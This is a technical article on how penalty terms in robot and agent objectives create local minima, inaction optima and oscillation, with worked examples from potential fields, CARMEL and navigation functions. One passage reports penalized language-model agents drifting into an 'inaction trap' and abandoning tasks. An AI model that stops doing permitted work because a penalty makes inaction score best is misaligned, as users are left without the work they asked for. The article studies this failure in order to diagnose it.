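# Penalty terms for forbidden outcomes and the local minima they create in agent objectives

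## What a penalty term does to an agent's objective

A penalty term is an amount that designers subtract from an agent's reward, or add to its cost, when the agent approaches or causes an unwanted outcome. Designers use penalty terms to keep robots away from people and walls, and to keep AI agents from running destructive commands or causing other side effects. The method is simple and often works, but it is known to sometimes make agents stop halfway through a task or never start. Roboticists have struggled with this problem since the 1980s. Researchers now see similar behavior in penalized AI agents, though it is not obvious whether it is the same failure.

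Take a delivery robot that carries parcels along an office corridor. Its designers reward it for reaching the right door and penalize it for coming close to people:

reward = task reward − λ × penalty

The penalty weight, λ (lambda), sets how much the penalty counts against the task. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for a delivery and loses 0.1 for every metre it drives, and the penalty is the number of seconds it spends within a metre of a person. The direct route is 20 metres long and takes the robot past people for 5 seconds, so it scores 8 − 5λ. A detour through the empty back hallway is 50 metres long and scores 5. The direct route scores higher when λ is below 0.6, and the detour scores higher when λ is above 0.6, as the designers intended. If the back hallway is locked, the direct route still scores 3 at λ = 1, so the robot delivers the parcel. At λ = 2 the direct route scores −2, so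 the robot does better to stand still, which scores 0.

Real reward functions have the same shape. In *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a robot to cross a crowd. The robot receives +10 for arriving, −20 for a collision, and a graded penalty that begins 0.25 metres from a person and reaches −2.5 at contact. It also loses 0.025 at every time step and gains 4 points per metre of progress, unless someone is within 0.25 metres, in which case it gains nothing for progress. *COLSON* (2025) uses a milder version, with 1 for arriving, −0.25 for a collision, and at most −0.1 per step for being too close.

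These numbers determine how much collision risk is worth taking. If only arrivals and collisions count, and a collision ends the attempt, a robot under the reward of Shen and colleagues does better on average by not trying when its chance of crashing is above one in three. Under the *COLSON* reward, a robot that crashes three times out of four still earns a positive reward on average. The harsher penalty did not make the robot freeze. In tests among 20 pedestrians, the policy that Shen and colleagues trained reached its goal in 94 to 99 percent of episodes, depending on how readily people made way, with a timeout rate of 0 percent.

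### The vocabulary of a decision problem

A state describes where the robot is, which way it faces, where the door is and where people stand at one moment. An action is what the robot does next, typically a velocity command. The reward is the number the robot receives after each action, here with the penalty already subtracted. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. A Markov decision process consists of the states, actions and rewards, together with the probability of each next state, which depends only on the present state and action.

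The value function gives the total future reward an agent can expect from a state, under a given policy or the best one. It matters because the next reward alone is a poor guide. The robot, for example, loses 0.1 points for every metre it moves toward the back hallway and gets the 10 points only at the end. A discount factor usually makes future rewards count for a little less than present ones. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a factor of 0.99 makes a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away worth 0.86. With a factor of 0, the agent is myopic, meaning it maximizes only its immediate reward.

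Control engineers mostly write objectives as costs to minimize, while machine learning researchers write them as rewards to maximize. LaValle (2020) explains in *Terminology* that the word "reinforcement" comes from this use of rewards. The two forms are equivalent, because reversing every sign turns a local minimum of cost into a local maximum of reward.

A local minimum is a point whose cost is lower than that of every nearby point but not the lowest overall. For a reward, the equivalent is a local maximum. The robot's cost is like a landscape laid over the floor plan, sloping down to the door, with a mound around each person. If two colleagues are chatting side by side in the corridor with a narrow gap between them, their mounds can create a hollow on the robot's side. From there, the cost rises if the robot steps forward onto the mounds or back up the slope. It also rises if the robot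 steps to either side, because that brings it closer to one of the colleagues.

If only one person stands in the way, the robot can still reach a saddle point, where the slope is zero but some direction leads downhill. Here the ground falls away to the left and right, so almost any disturbance frees the robot. Theorists worry about saddle points less than they used to. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) proves that gradient descent, the method of repeatedly stepping down the steepest slope, almost never ends at a saddle point if it starts from a random point and takes small enough steps. The proof assumes that at every saddle point the landscape curves strictly downward in at least one direction. It does not apply to the hollow in front of the two colleagues, which is a local minimum.

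### Three reasons why the robot stands still

A passerby who sees the robot standing still with a parcel on board cannot tell why it has stopped. At least three causes are possible, and they require different fixes.

A state-space trap is a point in the world where an agent that follows the local slope stops short of its goal. The robot does not learn or plan. It moves in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the cost most steeply, so two colleagues are enough to stop it even when the back hallway is open. A fly at a half-open window gets stuck in the same way, because it pushes toward the light and the way out begins with a move away from it. Computing the slope more accurately would not help the robot, but a better search would. With a map and a route planner, it takes the back hallway under the same penalty.

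A learning trap is a poor policy that training gets stuck on, either because small changes to it score worse or because the learner never tries them. Here the search is over policies and works by trial and error. The robot makes a batch of trips, and training shifts its policy toward whatever scored better. Suppose λ = 2 and the back hallway is open, so that the best policy scores 5. Early on, the robot drives more or less at random, spends most trips among people, and scores well below zero. Trips on which it hardly moves score about 0, so training favours hardly moving, and the robot never discovers the hallway. Better search helps here too, but it has to be better exploration of policies, such as more varied attempts or a few demonstrations of the detour.

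An agent in a learning trap can keep acting and failing instead of staying idle. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the attempt, and without a graded penalty for closeness, the arm's policy collapsed into colliding every time. Hao treated this as a failure to learn and changed the set-up so that attempts continued after a collision.

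An inaction optimum occurs when doing nothing is the best policy under the penalized objective, as with the delivery robot at λ = 2 when the hallway is locked. A search that returns inaction here has found the optimum, so a better search method would not change the result, whether it searches over routes or policies. Similarly, someone who leaves a five-euro refund unclaimed because the return postage costs eight euros has made no mistake. Getting the agent to act requires changing the problem, by lowering λ, changing what the penalty measures, increasing the reward for the task, or unlocking the door.

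Some designers penalize waiting instead. The reward in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) includes a constant penalty per time step to discourage idling. If standing still scored −3 for the delivery robot, the direct route, at −2, would again score higher. The robot would move because waiting had become worse, without any benefit to the people in the corridor.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) distinguishes side effects that would remain if an oracle supplied the optimal policy for a given reward from those that come from the learning algorithm. The same distinction helps diagnose why a delivery robot stands still. If the optimal policy for its objective also does nothing, the objective is at fault, but if that policy delivers the parcel, the search failed to find it. Nobody has such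 an oracle for a real office, but experimenters can run this test in a small simulated world with known rules, where dynamic programming computes the optimal policy exactly.

Inaction optima and learning traps are easy to confuse in practice. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained language-model agents with a penalty for each forbidden action, and they use the term "inaction trap" for both problems. When they trained with the penalty alone and no reward for finishing the task, success fell to zero in every run. That is an inaction optimum, since nothing in the objective favours acting. They also use the term for the stage of training when there is a reward for success but every attempt fails. The penalty is then often the only difference between attempts, and the policy drifts toward stopping. Finishing the task may well be the best policy throughout, in which case this is a learning trap,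 and lowering the penalty is only one of several possible fixes.

### Penalties and constraints

A large enough task reward can outweigh a penalty. At λ = 2, with the hallway locked, the robot leaves an ordinary parcel undelivered. If the parcel is urgent and worth 15 points, the direct route scores 3 after the penalty, so the robot drives past people to deliver it. If the robot must instead maximize its task reward under a constraint of spending no more than 2 seconds within a metre of anyone, it can't take the direct route, however much the parcel is worth. A constraint can also leave the robot standing still if no permitted route exists.

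Hao's arm shows how little a forbidden outcome can reduce an agent's reward. The simulated pillars had no solid body, each step inside one subtracted 0.2, and reaching the goal added 5, so it would have taken 25 steps inside a pillar to cancel the bonus. Policies that Hao trained with this penalty mostly avoided the pillars but passed them with an average clearance of only 9.6 millimetres. Making the penalty 25 times as large left the clearance at 9.9 millimetres, while a graded penalty that began 8 centimetres from the surface widened it to 47.9. Hao also tested the arm on thicker pillars than it had met in training. At the greatest thickness, it reached the goal without a collision in 89.4 percent of trials with the graded term and 9.5 percent without it. However, at the end of training on the original pillars, the arm reached its goal 93.5 percent of the time with the graded term and 99.0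 percent without it. The shape of a penalty can therefore matter more than its weight, and either can change which policy is best.

For well-behaved (convex) problems, the right λ makes a penalty equivalent to a constraint, a reading of λ that Lindner and colleagues mention. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example in which this fails, adapted here to the delivery robot. A dial x runs from 0 (timid) to π/2 (bold). As x increases, the delivery delay, cos x, falls from 1 to 0, and the robot's closeness to people, sin x, rises from 0 to 1. If closeness is limited to 0.5, the best setting is x = π/6, with a delay of 0.87. Suppose the robot instead minimizes cos x + λ sin x with no limit on closeness. The minimum is at full boldness for any λ below 1 and at full timidity for any λ above 1. At λ = 1 the two extremes tie at a total of 1, while the compromise at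 x = π/6 totals 1.37. No value of λ produces the compromise, and near λ = 1 a tiny adjustment switches the robot from ignoring people to avoiding them however slow delivery becomes.

Even where a suitable λ exists, it can be hard to find. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 percent, and tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. With the 14 smallest weights the average fell well short, and with the six largest it overshot to 75 percent or more. They concede that a finer sweep might have found a weight that worked, and that a penalty is the better tool for discouraging something when there is no clear threshold. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defends penalties more strongly, saying that they satisfy constraints only approximately but that in practice this is much more robust than exact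 satisfaction. The delivery robot needs a constraint if the metre of distance is a strict requirement, and a penalty if it is only a preference.

The robots that made these problems famous followed an artificial potential field, which combines an attraction to the goal with repulsions from obstacles. In *Comparative Analysis of Control Barrier Functions and Artificial Potential Fields*, Singletary, Klingebiel and colleagues (2020) simulated a robot that reached its goal, got stuck in a local minimum or began to oscillate, depending only on how far the repulsion extended. That robot had a penalty in its objective and also followed the local slope. Many AI agents have a penalty but don't follow the local slope, including agents with impact regularizers, which penalize an agent for how far its effects depart from a reference course of events. Which of the robotics failures come from the penalty,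 and which come from following the slope? An agent that plans its whole route should escape failures caused by following the slope, but if the penalty is the cause, better planning will make the agent stop more reliably.

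## How repulsive fields trap robots and make them oscillate

In the early 1980s, most robots avoided collisions by following a path that a program had computed and passed to the motors. Computing the path took far longer than the robot took to react. Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, described the artificial potential field as a faster method, since a computer can use the robot's current position to calculate the attractive and repulsive forces. Khatib traces the work to a robot arm in Montpellier in 1978. By 1986, the control loop ran 225 times a second on an industrial arm. J. R. Andrews and Neville Hogan had also proposed imaginary forces for robots in 1983.

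In the 1986 paper, Khatib warned of the main weakness, which is that local minima can occur in a cluttered environment and hold the robot in a stable position short of its goal. Khatib meant the field to complement planning, and suggested that a planner choose intermediate goals while the field handled the details of the motion between them, but many later robots used the field without a planner.

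### The potential and its force

The potential has two parts, both of which are costs. The attractive part grows with the square of the distance to the goal:

U_att = ½ K_att ‖x − goal‖²

The repulsive part depends on ρ, the distance from the robot to the obstacle's surface. It is zero beyond a range ρ₀, and within that range it is

U_rep = ½ K_rep (1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)²

The repulsive term grows without limit as the robot nears the obstacle's surface. K_rep is the equivalent of the penalty weight λ, and K_att weights the task. Khatib chose ρ₀ based on the arm's speed and how quickly it could brake.

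The robot moves down the slope of the total, so the force is minus the gradient. For the attractive part, that is K_att times the vector from the robot to the goal. For the repulsive part, the chain rule gives the derivative of U_rep with respect to ρ, which is −K_rep (1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)/ρ², multiplied by the gradient of ρ. If the obstacle is round, the gradient of ρ is the unit vector n that points from the obstacle's centre to the robot. The repulsive force is therefore

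F_rep = K_rep (1/ρ − 1/ρ₀) (1/ρ²) n

and it points straight away from the obstacle. Singletary and colleagues print this gradient with a vector from the goal where the vector from the obstacle should be. Taken literally, their formula would drive a robot near an obstacle toward the goal, so it is presumably a misprint. Li and Sun (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Artificial Potential Fields and Safety Filters*, give the same potentials with the force in the correct direction.

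### Two pillars and a gap

In this example, the goal is at (0, 0) and a robot is at (4, 0), with distances in metres. Both K values are 1, and ρ₀ is 1. Two round pillars of radius 0.5 stand at (2, 0.7) and (2, −0.7), which leaves a gap 0.4 metres wide on the straight line to the goal. The robot is a point, so it could fit through.

The robot moves along the line, comes within range of the pillars at x = 3.33, and stops at x = 2.85, 0.60 metres from the surface of each pillar. Each pillar pushes it with a force of (1/0.60 − 1)/0.60², or about 1.85. The sideways parts of the two pushes cancel. About 77 percent of each push points back along the line, for a total of 2.85, which balances the attraction toward the goal.

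Zero force could still mean a saddle point, so the curvature of the potential has to be checked in both directions. Each pillar contributes a curvature of 3/ρ⁴ − 2/ρ³ ≈ 13.85 along the direction of its own push, because the repulsion gets steeper as the robot gets closer. At right angles to the push it contributes −1.85/1.10 ≈ −1.68, where 1.10 is the distance to the pillar's centre. The attraction adds 1 in every direction. The push has 0.595 of its squared length along the line and 0.405 across it, so the totals are:

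along the line: 1 + 2 (0.595 × 13.85 − 0.405 × 1.68) ≈ 16.1

across the line: 1 + 2 (0.405 × 13.85 − 0.595 × 1.68) ≈ 10.2

Both are positive, so the point is a true local minimum.

The potential is 4.5 where the robot stops, about 18 in the middle of the gap and 0 at the goal. A path around the outside of either pillar rises only to 5.35 and then descends to the goal. The robot started at a potential of 8, so it never needed to exceed its starting potential. The goal is still the best point under this objective, so this is a state-space trap.

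Replace the two pillars with a single one at (2, 0), directly in the way, and the trap disappears. The forces now balance at x = 3.04. The curvature along the line is still positive, but the curvature across it is

K_att × (1 − distance to goal / distance to pillar's centre) = 1 − 3.04/1.04 ≈ −1.9

A pillar between the robot and the goal is always closer than the goal, so this number is negative and the balance point is a saddle. If K_att is 1 per second, a sideways error of one millimetre grows tenfold about every 1.2 seconds, and the robot slides round the pillar. With two pillars, the push from the nearer one outweighs this effect.

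Whether the robot gets trapped also depends on the obstacle's shape. The repulsion from a flat wall doesn't change as the robot slides along it, so only the attraction affects the sideways curvature, and it makes the curvature positive. One flat wall across the line to the goal is therefore enough to trap the robot. In *Manipulator Control with Superquadric Artificial Potential Functions*, Volpe and Khosla (1990) designed a repulsion that closely follows the shapes of many objects without creating a local minimum when added to a spherically symmetric attraction. Rounding off each obstacle is not enough when several stand close together, as the two pillars show.

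With the two pillars, a smaller penalty removes the trap on the line only when K_rep falls below about 0.061, a sixteenth of its original value. At that weight, a robot that meets a single pillar head-on gets within 0.25 metres of its surface before the forces balance, compared with 0.54 metres at the original weight. Shortening the range also removes the trap, but only once ρ₀ is down to about 0.22 metres, just over half the width of the gap. A fast or heavy robot may not be able to stop in that distance.

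### CARMEL's four faults

Johann Borenstein and Yoram Koren at the University of Michigan spent several years driving a real robot with a field of this kind. The robot, CARMEL, weighed about 125 kilograms, had a ring of sonar sensors 0.8 metres across and drove at up to 0.8 metres per second. Their virtual force field used a map of 10-centimetre cells, each storing a number for the certainty that an obstacle was there. Within a window of 33 by 33 cells around the robot, every occupied cell repelled it with a force proportional to that certainty and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The target attracted it with a constant force, and the robot steered in the direction of the combined force.

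It worked well much of the time. Borenstein and Koren (1991), in *The Vector Field Histogram*, report that CARMEL typically crossed an obstacle course at an average of 0.5 metres per second as long as the obstacles were at least 1.8 metres apart. In a companion paper, Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, list four faults that they consider inherent to potential fields, whatever the implementation:

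- The robot gets caught in local minima, for instance in a U-shaped dead end.
- It may turn away from a gap between two close obstacles, such as a doorway, even if it would fit.
- It can start to oscillate while driving beside an obstacle.
- It oscillates more severely in a narrow corridor.

The doorway problem resembles the problem with the two pillars. The two sides of the frame together push the robot away from the opening, and whether it continues depends on how hard the target pulls. Oscillation is a different problem, because a robot can swerve from side to side where the field has no minimum. It may be making progress toward its goal until it hits something.

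Koren and Borenstein ruled out noisy sonar as the cause of the oscillations in these runs by switching off the sensors and entering the obstacles into the map by hand, while the real robot, CARMEL, still drove. CARMEL adjusted its path smoothly in a wide corridor where one wall jutted inward after four metres, but in a narrow corridor with the same kind of jog, it swerved more and more widely until it collided.

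### Why the robot swerves

Koren and Borenstein traced the swerving to a steep field combined with a robot that takes time to turn. Their derivation starts with CARMEL driving beside a long wall, with the target on the other side. The robot's distance from the wall is d, and θ is the angle between the target's direction and the perpendicular to the wall. When θ is near zero, the target is almost straight across the wall from the robot.

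The wall pushes the robot away with a force F_r = F_rx (W/d)ⁿ, where F_rx is a constant, W is the robot's width and n is 2 in their system. The target pulls with a constant force F_ct. Part of that pull, F_ct cos θ, points into the wall, and the rest, F_ct sin θ, points along it. The steering program wants the robot to head in the direction of the total force, at an angle δ to the wall:

tan δ = (F_r − F_ct cos θ) / (F_ct sin θ)

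If the robot drifts away from the wall, the push weakens and the desired heading swings back toward the wall. For small angles, it swings by N radians for every metre of drift:

N = n f Wⁿ / (dⁿ⁺¹ sin θ)

Here f = F_rx/F_ct, the ratio of repulsion to attraction. N measures how steep the field is from the robot's point of view.

CARMEL can't take up the desired heading at once. If φ is its actual heading, the program requests a turning rate of k(δ − φ), where k is the steering gain, and the motor approaches that rate with a time constant τ. Writing a prime for each derivative with respect to time,

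τφ″ + φ′ = k(δ − φ)

At speed V the robot moves sideways at about Vφ, so δ changes at a rate of −NVφ, provided that θ changes slowly. Differentiating the steering equation and substituting this rate gives

τφ‴ + φ″ + kφ′ + kNVφ = 0

The program also works from slightly old information, because it recalculates the force only every T seconds. The φ in the last term is therefore the heading T seconds earlier, which is roughly φ − Tφ′ when T is short:

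τφ‴ + φ″ + k(1 − NVT)φ′ + kNVφ = 0

A standard result called the Routh criterion settles whether a disturbance dies out. For an equation of this form, the product of the two middle coefficients must exceed the product of the first and last. That means k(1 − NVT) must be greater than τkNV, which simplifies to

N × V × (T + τ) < 1

V(T + τ) is roughly how far the robot travels before its steering responds. If the desired heading changes by more than a radian over that distance, each correction arrives too late and overshoots. Higher speed, a longer delay and a heavier robot with a slower motor all make this more likely. This condition does not depend on the steering gain k, so in this model steering harder or more gently does not help.

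Koren and Borenstein give V = 0.8 metres per second, T = 0.065 seconds, τ = 0.3 seconds and an average f of 0.8 for their corridor runs. CARMEL therefore travelled about 0.29 metres before its steering responded.

Beside a wall, the robot settles where the push equals the part of the pull that points into the wall, at d = W (f/cos θ)^(1/n). Putting this into the criterion gives a minimum distance for stable driving:

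d > n V (T + τ) / tan θ

In one run, CARMEL drove fairly straight along a wall until it reached a break at θ = 20 degrees, then began to oscillate. With the corridor settings and a width of 0.8 metres, the robot would settle 0.74 metres from the wall at that angle, but stability would require 1.60 metres, so the formula correctly predicts the oscillation. To settle far enough away, the robot would need an f of about 3.8, nearly five times the value used.

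### Corridors

In a corridor, the same increase in f makes things worse. A robot on the centre line has a wall on each side, and any drift strengthens one push while weakening the other, so N is twice as large. With the target straight ahead, sin θ is 1. The criterion becomes

Lⁿ⁺¹ > 2 n Wⁿ V (T + τ) f

Koren and Borenstein state this formula without defining L. The factor of 2 fits only if L is the distance from the centre line to each wall, or half the width of the corridor. With their figures,

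L³ > 2 × 2 × 0.8² × 0.8 × 0.365 × 0.8 ≈ 0.60

so L must be at least 0.84 metres. A robot 0.8 metres wide would need a corridor about 1.7 metres wide to drive steadily at full speed. That is close to the 1.8 metres between obstacles that Borenstein and Koren report from their courses, although CARMEL averaged a lower speed there.

Slowing down helps only modestly, because L depends on the cube root of the speed. At half speed, the corridor still has to be 1.3 metres wide. At 12 centimetres per second, the speed of an earlier robot that Koren and Borenstein cite, 0.9 metres would be enough if the delays stayed the same, which leaves only 5 centimetres of clearance on each side of the robot. They argue that other researchers had missed the oscillations by working in simulation or driving their robots slowly.

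No single value of f suits every place. Koren and Borenstein chose 0.8 by driving CARMEL at full speed toward a small obstacle and finding the ratio at which it barely avoided a collision, so a smaller value risked a crash. In a corridor 1.2 metres wide, the criterion requires f to be below 0.29, while the wall at 20 degrees requires more than 3.8. A designer could vary f by location, but the robot would then have to identify what kind of place it was in, and the method was appealing because it didn't require that.

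The exact widths deserve some caution because the model assumes small angles and leaves out a corrective network in CARMEL's steering controller, and because the grid made the effective f vary with distance. The grid also made the force change abruptly. Moving from six cells away to five raises the force from an occupied cell by more than 40 percent, and beside an obstacle the direction of the total force could swing by up to 180 degrees. Borenstein and Koren smoothed the steering signal with a filter, but this added a delay that slowed the robot's response to unexpected obstacles and, by the criterion above, brought it closer to oscillating.

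They eventually gave up on potential fields. They thought the basic mistake was compressing hundreds of map cells into a single force, because the sum doesn't show where the openings are. Their replacement, the vector field histogram, counts the obstacles in each direction around the robot and steers toward the direction with few obstacles that is closest to the target. If the opening is narrow, it aims for the middle. With the same hardware, CARMEL crossed densely cluttered courses at an average of 0.6 to 0.7 metres per second without oscillating.

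Repulsive forces had failed as the robot's main guide, but Borenstein and colleagues later found them useful as a small correction to a direction chosen another way. *OmniNav* (Holt, Borenstein and colleagues, 1996) used the histogram to choose a direction for a large, irregularly shaped robot and added repulsive forces around its edges to keep its corners off the obstacles. These forces fall off with the fifth power of distance, so they act only at very close range. In narrow passages the program gives the chosen direction more weight so that the forces can't override it. In simulation the robot kept at least 10 centimetres from every obstacle.

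### Tuning the range

Another parameter to adjust is the range of the repulsion, ρ₀. In Singletary and colleagues' simulation, a robot had to travel from (0, 0) to (3, 5) past two obstacles centred at (1, 2) and (2.5, 3), staying at least 0.5 metres from each centre. Both K values were 1. The last column of the table gives the curvature of the repulsion at the edge of its range, K_rep/ρ₀⁴, calculated here from the potential.

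| Range ρ₀ (metres) | Outcome in the simulation | Curvature at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reaches the goal | 1 |
| 0.5 | gets stuck | 16 |
| 0.25 | reaches the goal | 256 |
| 0.1 | oscillates | 10,000 |

Neither lengthening nor shortening the range is reliably safer. A designer who started at 1 and saw the robot get stuck with a range of 0.5 might conclude that shorter ranges were worse and never try 0.25. One who went from 0.5 to 0.25 might expect 0.1 to be even better.

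The oscillation at a range of 0.1 has much the same cause as CARMEL's, although the simulated robot has no mass and no motor. The simulation moves the robot in time steps and holds its velocity constant during each one, which acts as a delay. Near a balance point, the swerves grow if the time step multiplied by the curvature exceeds 2. With steps of one millisecond, a robot would settle smoothly at a range of 0.25 and oscillate at 0.1. A shorter-range repulsion has to be steeper to stop the robot in less distance, so the robot has to react faster to avoid oscillating.

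The failure at 0.5 is harder to explain. Singletary and colleagues attribute it to a local minimum. But if the repulsions from the two obstacles are simply added, the potential in their paper has only two saddle points at that setting and no minimum apart from the goal. A detail of the simulation, such as how it combines the obstacles, may be responsible. The run still shows the risk of tuning by trial and error, but the two pillars are a better example of a true minimum.

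### Getting out of a trap

Many researchers kept the potential field and added a routine for escaping local minima. Park, Lee and Son (2005) propose a typical one in *Real-Time Path Planning in Unknown Environments Using a Virtual Hill*. If the robot has moved less than a set distance in a set time, the program treats it as trapped, switches off the attraction to the goal and adds two forces. One pushes the robot along the outline of the nearest obstacle, in a direction chosen from the positions of the goal and the robot, and the other keeps it from straying too far from that obstacle. The robot follows the outline until it is clear of the trap, and the program then switches the attraction back on.

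Park and colleagues prove that the total force is never zero while the hill is active, because the push along the outline remains. In their experiments, the robot, which could detect obstacles up to 1.5 metres away, escaped a closed aisle that had trapped it under the ordinary field. The proof rules out standing still, but a robot can keep moving without reaching its goal, for example by circling an obstacle or returning to the same trap once the attraction is back. The method also adds several parameters, which Park and colleagues tuned by trial and error. If the threshold for being trapped is too strict, the robot wastes time at the minimum, and if it is too loose, a robot that has merely slowed down takes a detour.

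*The virtual wall approach to limit cycle avoidance for unmanned ground vehicles* deals with robots that keep moving inside an enclosure whose opening faces away from the goal. Its method detects the repeated path, backs the robot out and then steers it away from the enclosure. This requires a record of where the robot has been and a local map of the obstacles, neither of which the basic potential field needs.

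Koren and Borenstein tried recovery rules on CARMEL but dropped them because the resulting routes were often poor. Instead, they had the program detect traps and then call a global path planner. This brought back the planning that potential fields had made unnecessary, but only when the robot was stuck. Other researchers tried to design a potential without traps, one whose only minimum is at the goal.

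## Navigation functions: potentials with a single minimum

Rimon and Koditschek (1988), in *Exact robot navigation using cost functions*, built a potential with a single minimum and called it a navigation function. A robot that uses one still follows the local slope, and obstacles still repel it. If it reaches the goal, then robots got trapped earlier because of the shape of the potentials they used, not because of slope-following alone.

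### The four conditions

A navigation function φ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every point of the free space, meaning everywhere the robot can be without hitting anything. It has to meet four conditions, which LaValle's *Navigation function in the sense of Rimon-Koditschek* puts in plain form:

- φ is smooth. It then has a slope at every point, and the controller can turn that slope directly into motor commands.
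- φ has exactly one local minimum, at the goal. This rules out state-space traps. It also requires the free space to be in one piece, since no potential can lead a robot out of a sealed room.
- φ equals 1 everywhere on the boundary of the free space and is lower inside. Downhill therefore always leads away from a wall. A heavy robot can coast uphill, but if it starts from rest at a value below 1 and friction only drains its energy, it can't climb to 1 and hit something. Unlike Khatib's repulsion, φ needs only finite motor forces.
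- φ has no degenerate critical points. A critical point is one where the slope is zero, and it is degenerate if the curvature is also zero in some direction, as on a plateau. Without such points, any place other than the goal where the robot could balance has a direction that curves strictly downward, so the robot can't get stuck on a plateau.

### Why one pillar forces a saddle point

The conditions allow saddle points because a smooth potential can't avoid them once the room contains an obstacle. Koditschek (1987) used topology to study this limit in *Exact robot navigation by means of potential functions*.

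Suppose a closed ring of robots surrounds the only pillar in a round room, and they all follow the same slope. The slope changes smoothly, so neighbouring robots stay close together, and the ring stretches and bends but never breaks. If every robot reached the goal, the ring would shrink to a point, which it can't do without passing through the pillar. So at least one robot never arrives. It starts behind the pillar, between the robots that go round the left side and those that go round the right, and it stops at a saddle point.

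In a flat room, every additional obstacle adds at least one saddle. The starting points that lead to a saddle form a curve with no area, so a robot placed at random has zero probability of starting on it. Rimon and Koditschek therefore guarantee arrival at the goal only from almost every starting point, and no smooth potential can do better. An abrupt rule, such as always passing obstacles on the left, could bring every robot to the goal, but it would not follow the slope of a smooth potential. Robots that start close to the curve still arrive, but they slow down near the saddle, where the slope is almost zero.

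### The formula for round obstacles

Suppose the room is a disc of radius ρ₀ centred on the origin, with M round obstacles inside it. Obstacle i has its centre at qᵢ and radius ρᵢ, and q is the robot's position. Each boundary gets a factor that is zero on the boundary and positive in the free space:

β₀ = ρ₀² − ‖q‖² for the outer wall

βᵢ = ‖q − qᵢ‖² − ρᵢ² for each obstacle

Their product, β, is zero if the robot is touching anything. The ratio ‖q − goal‖^(2k) / β, where k is a positive integer chosen by the designer, is therefore zero at the goal and infinite at every boundary.

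Two further steps turn the ratio into a navigation function. Replacing the ratio r with r/(1 + r) squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, and taking the k-th root restores a proper bowl shape at the goal, where the high power had made the ratio too flat. The result is

φ = ‖q − goal‖² / (‖q − goal‖^(2k) + β(q))^(1/k)

Both steps preserve the order of values, so away from the goal they don't move critical points or turn saddles into minima.

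Raising k strengthens the attraction relative to the repulsion, much as lowering the penalty weight does. But φ remains exactly 1 on every boundary no matter how large k is, so raising k doesn't make the robot accept collisions to get closer to the goal.

To see why a large k removes the unwanted minima, set the slope of the ratio to zero. The strengths of the attraction and the repulsion must then match:

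2k / ‖q − goal‖ = ‖∇β‖ / β

The left side grows with k. The right side is large only where β is close to zero, so as k increases, any remaining balance points must lie closer to a boundary. Near the outer wall, the attraction and the wall's repulsion both push the robot into the room, so they can't balance. At a balance point near a round obstacle, the obstacle lies between the robot and the goal. Stepping sideways along the surface brings the robot closer to the goal while keeping it the same distance from the obstacle. This lowers the potential, so the point is a saddle. Rimon and Koditschek prove that for every arrangement of separate round obstacles there is a threshold N such that the goal is the only minimum whenever k is at least N.

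### The two pillars again

Put the two pillars that trapped the robot under Khatib's field in a round room of radius 10 metres, with the goal at the centre. On the line through the gap, at a distance x from the goal on the pillars' side, a robot balances where

2k/x + 2x/(100 − x²) = 4(x − 2) / ((x − 2)² + 0.24)

The left side is the attraction plus the push from the outer wall, and the right side is the push from the pillars.

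At k = 1 the potential has a true minimum 5.66 metres from the goal, on the empty side of the room, where nothing stands between the robot and the goal. This trap arises because each pillar's factor grows with the square of the distance, so two of them together outgrow the numerator and repel the robot even from far away. At k = 2 the numerator grows fast enough to remove the trap.

In front of the gap, the push from the pillars peaks at 4.08. At k = 5, the left side is 4.07 at the same spot, and the robot gets stuck in a true minimum 2.81 metres from the goal. At k = 6, the left side exceeds the push all along the line, and the robot drives through the gap.

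At k = 4 the robot also has a balance point in front of the gap, 3.57 metres from the goal, but it is a saddle. Raising k to 5 therefore creates a trap, and raising it to 6 removes it. The theorem guarantees success only above the threshold, so a designer who tests a few small values can be misled, as with the range of Khatib's repulsion.

Lang and Rimon (2026), in *Feedback-Based Mobile Robot Navigation in 3-D Environments Using Artificial Potential Functions*, give an explicit value of k above which no balance point lies outside a thin layer around the boundaries. For the two pillars, this value is more than 600, because the layer around one pillar must not reach the other. The formula is safe but very conservative. In their simulation of a room with ten obstacles, three starting points led to local minima at k = 9 and none did at k = 11. Complicated obstacles need a larger k. For a truss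 they assembled from 36 spheres and cylinders, all 100 test runs got stuck at k = 10, while k = 40 worked. When they merged the 36 factors into a single smooth one, no run got stuck at k = 10.

### What a large k does to the slope

A large k makes φ nearly flat far from the obstacles. Once the robot is more than a metre from the goal, ‖q − goal‖^(2k) is much larger than β, and φ is almost exactly 1 over most of the room. In the room with the two pillars, at k = 6 and 4 metres from the goal, the slope is 0.000018 per metre. A robot whose speed in metres per second equals the slope would need about ten hours to cover the first metre. At k = 20, φ differs from 1 by less than one part in 10²², and double-precision arithmetic rounds it to 1, so the robot stops even though the exact function has no minimum there.

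Lang and Rimon reduce the problem by taking the k-th root before squeezing the ratio, which gives

ψ = ‖q − goal‖² / (‖q − goal‖² + β^(1/k))

The critical points away from the goal stay where they were, but with k = 6 the slope at the same spot is now 0.029 per metre, about 1,600 times as steep as before. In their simulation at k = 11, robots that followed ψ reached the goal within 80 seconds from every starting point tested, while some that followed φ took more than 900 seconds.

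### Obstacles that are not round

The argument about stepping sideways depends on the obstacle's shape. Along a long, flat side, a sideways step can take the robot further from the goal, which is how a single flat wall traps a robot under Khatib's field. *Navigation of a Quadratic Potential with Ellipsoidal Obstacles* (2019) likewise notes that the formula may fail to bring the robot to its goal when obstacles are stretched.

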